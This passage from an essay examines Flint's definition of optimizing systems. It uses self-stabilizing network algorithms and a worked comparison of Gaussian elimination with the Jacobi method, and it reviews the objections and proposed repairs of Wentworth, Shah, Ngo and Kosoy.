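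Networks without loops can recover without a reset. Varghese, Arora and Gouda consider a tree, in which every machine except the root has one parent. Each machine compares its state with its parent's and changes its own if they don't match. The links at the root become correct first, then those one level further out, so recovery takes time proportional to the height of the tree. In a network with loops, a change that corrects one link may make another incorrect.

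Extra memory can also shorten recovery. Devismes and colleagues convert any algorithm that runs in synchronized rounds and then stops into a self-stabilizing one. If the original takes T rounds, one version of their method produces an algorithm that recovers in on the order of D + T rounds, where D is the greatest distance between two machines. The memory per machine grows by a factor on the order of B, an upper limit on T. An algorithm that uses 100 bits per machine and has a limit of 20 rounds would need on the order of 2,000 bits per machine.

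Any of these converted algorithms meets Flint's definition as fully as Dijkstra's ring does, since it reaches its target from every state. But the original algorithm may have been unable to recover from even a single fault. A reset adds this ability through code that would work equally well with a different algorithm and target.

### A solver with nothing to disturb

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, objected that Flint's definition excludes too much. His example was a program that finds the minimum of a convex function by differentiating it symbolically and solving algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. The program doesn't produce a series of improving estimates, so there is no convergence for a disturbance to interrupt. Wentworth added that the usual statement of an optimization problem doesn't mention time, and he was surprised that a definition of optimization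 should need it.

Flint accepted that people would normally call such methods optimization, but replied that many of them contain an iterative method. The quadratic formula, for example, requires a square root, which computers often find by iteration. He also argued that direct methods lack the property that interested him, because nothing in them corrects an error made partway through. His example was Gaussian elimination, which solves linear equations by removing one unknown at a time. Elimination is still a standard way to solve linear systems, so the objection applies to a common case.

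Consider the convex function 2x² + xy + 1.5y² − 9x − 5y. Its slopes are zero when

4x + y = 9

x + 3y = 5

Elimination subtracts a quarter of the first equation from the second, which leaves 2.75y = 2.75. So y is 1, and x is (9 − 1)/4 = 2. If a fault changes y to 5 just before the program calculates x, then x comes out as 1 and the program stops at (1, 5).

The Jacobi method replaces x with (9 − y)/4 and y with (5 − x)/3 at each step. If a fault moves the estimate from the solution, (2, 1), to (2, 5), the next estimates are (1, 1), (2, 1.33), (1.92, 1) and (2, 1.03). Every two steps divide the error by 12. The comparison supports Flint's distinction between the two methods.

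The distinction disappears, however, if the direct solver runs in a loop, repeating the whole elimination forever and rereading the original coefficients on each pass. After the same fault, the next pass gives exactly (2, 1). The looping solver recovers from any change to x, y or its intermediate results, so it is an optimizing system by Flint's definition. It also resembles "replace x with c", except that it calculates the new values before writing them.

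The two solvers still differ in whether they use the current estimate. After the fault that changed y to 5, the Jacobi method needs 13 steps to bring both errors below one millionth. The method would need only six if the fault had changed y by 0.001. A pass of elimination takes the same work in both cases, because it ignores the current values of x and y. Bitton, Emek and Izumi's result for networks similarly relates the recovery time to the amount of damage.

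In a later exchange, someone asked Wentworth why the program's initial memory couldn't serve as the starting point. He replied that the initial states and the target might not overlap, whereas Flint's definition treats the target as part of the starting set. But the basin includes every state that leads to the target, including those in which the program has already stopped at the right answer. It is also larger than the target, because y can hold any number before the program first writes to it without affecting the result. A single run of elimination therefore meets the definition if the disturbance comes early enough.

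Wentworth also replied to Flint's point about hidden iteration by saying that the iterative part often solves only a subproblem. For example, the solutions of x² − 6x + 7 = 0 are 3 + √2 and 3 − √2. A program that uses Newton's rule to compute √2 can recover if someone overwrites its estimate with another positive number, but not if someone changes the stored 3 to a 4. Wentworth thought that much reasoning might work this way, in which case aligning the parts of an AI system that solve subproblems might not align the whole system.

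### Proposed repairs

Dovetail's *Defining optimization* notes that most attempts to define optimization count any system with an attractor, however simple. It discusses these systems under the heading "Attractors as boring optimization", accepting that they are optimizers but treating agents as the more interesting class. On this view, the clearing program is a boring optimizer.

The commenter who proposed the dummy variables suggested choosing the state space by Occam's razor, which favours the simplest adequate description. This would remove the dummies from the ring but would not affect the clearing program, whose only variable is the one it clears. The simplest description may also leave out something important. The constant 2 never changes in an undisturbed run of Flint's program, so a simple description could omit it. That description could not then represent the change to the constant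 that makes the program compute √3 instead.

The commenter also noted that two people might disagree about which description is simplest. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and switching programming languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. The commenter hoped for a similar guarantee about optimizing systems but thought it might be impossible.

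Another possible fix is to measure how hard the target is to reach. The same commenter suggested taking into account how many other optimizing systems share the target, but didn't say how to count them. An older definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which *The ground of optimization* discusses, is based on how unlikely an equally good or better outcome is to arise spontaneously. If that means picking a state at random from the basin, and all target states are equally good, the result in bits is the same ratio as before. The result changes with the baseline, so if a variable would hold 0 half the time anyway, finding a 0 there counts as only one bit.

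One could instead measure difficulty by the least work any program needs to reach the target. This is always small for a single fixed target, because a program can contain the answer, as the √2 assignment does. The measure is more informative for a family of problems, such as finding √c for every positive c. But it is usually very hard to prove that no program could solve such a family with less work than a known method.

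Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, kept Flint's definition and added a measure of generality. In his scheme, an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment creates an optimizing system for the task's target. The object is more general if it solves more tasks, more varied ones, or the same ones faster and more robustly. Flint liked the idea but noted that a robot needs some information about each goal, and that entering new coordinates, strictly speaking, makes it a different object. The program "replace x with c" raises the same difficulty. If entering a new c is allowed, the program solves every task of the form "make x equal to c", so the score has to depend on the variety of tasks, not their number. Shah restricted his scheme to "interesting" tasks, such as building a chair, but didn't define the word.

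Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who proposed the rock in a box as a counterexample, preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs rather than by its outcomes. He worried that one can't measure the size of a disturbance without already knowing which part of the system does the optimizing, since flicking a switch can turn off an entire AI. As a first attempt, he proposed that an agent is an optimizer if it "does planning via abstraction towards some goal".

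This would exclude the clearing program, and it could include a one-step solver that plans. But Ngo noted that it also excludes evolution and probably needed broadening. It would also require defining what counts as having a goal. Flint's square-root program has an unused line that calculates (x² − 2)², and deleting it would remove the objective function without changing any estimate. Dijkstra's ring has no line that specifies its target.

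Kosoy thought the essential thing missing was learning. In her account, an agent can steer a whole class of environments towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. She argued that if we ignore learning, "optimization risks" would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for very different solutions than AI risk does.

Dijkstra's ring satisfies part of this condition, because it reaches its target under every daemon without information about which one is operating. The clearing program also works in any environment that doesn't change its code or constant. Neither learns, because each applies a fixed rule regardless of what has happened before. Kosoy's condition can exclude them only if it requires a system to gather and use information about its environment. Newton's rule for √c doesn't meet that stricter condition either, since someone has to supply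 c. That doesn't count against Kosoy's proposal as an account of agents, but the proposal would not work as a definition of optimization that is meant to include numerical methods.
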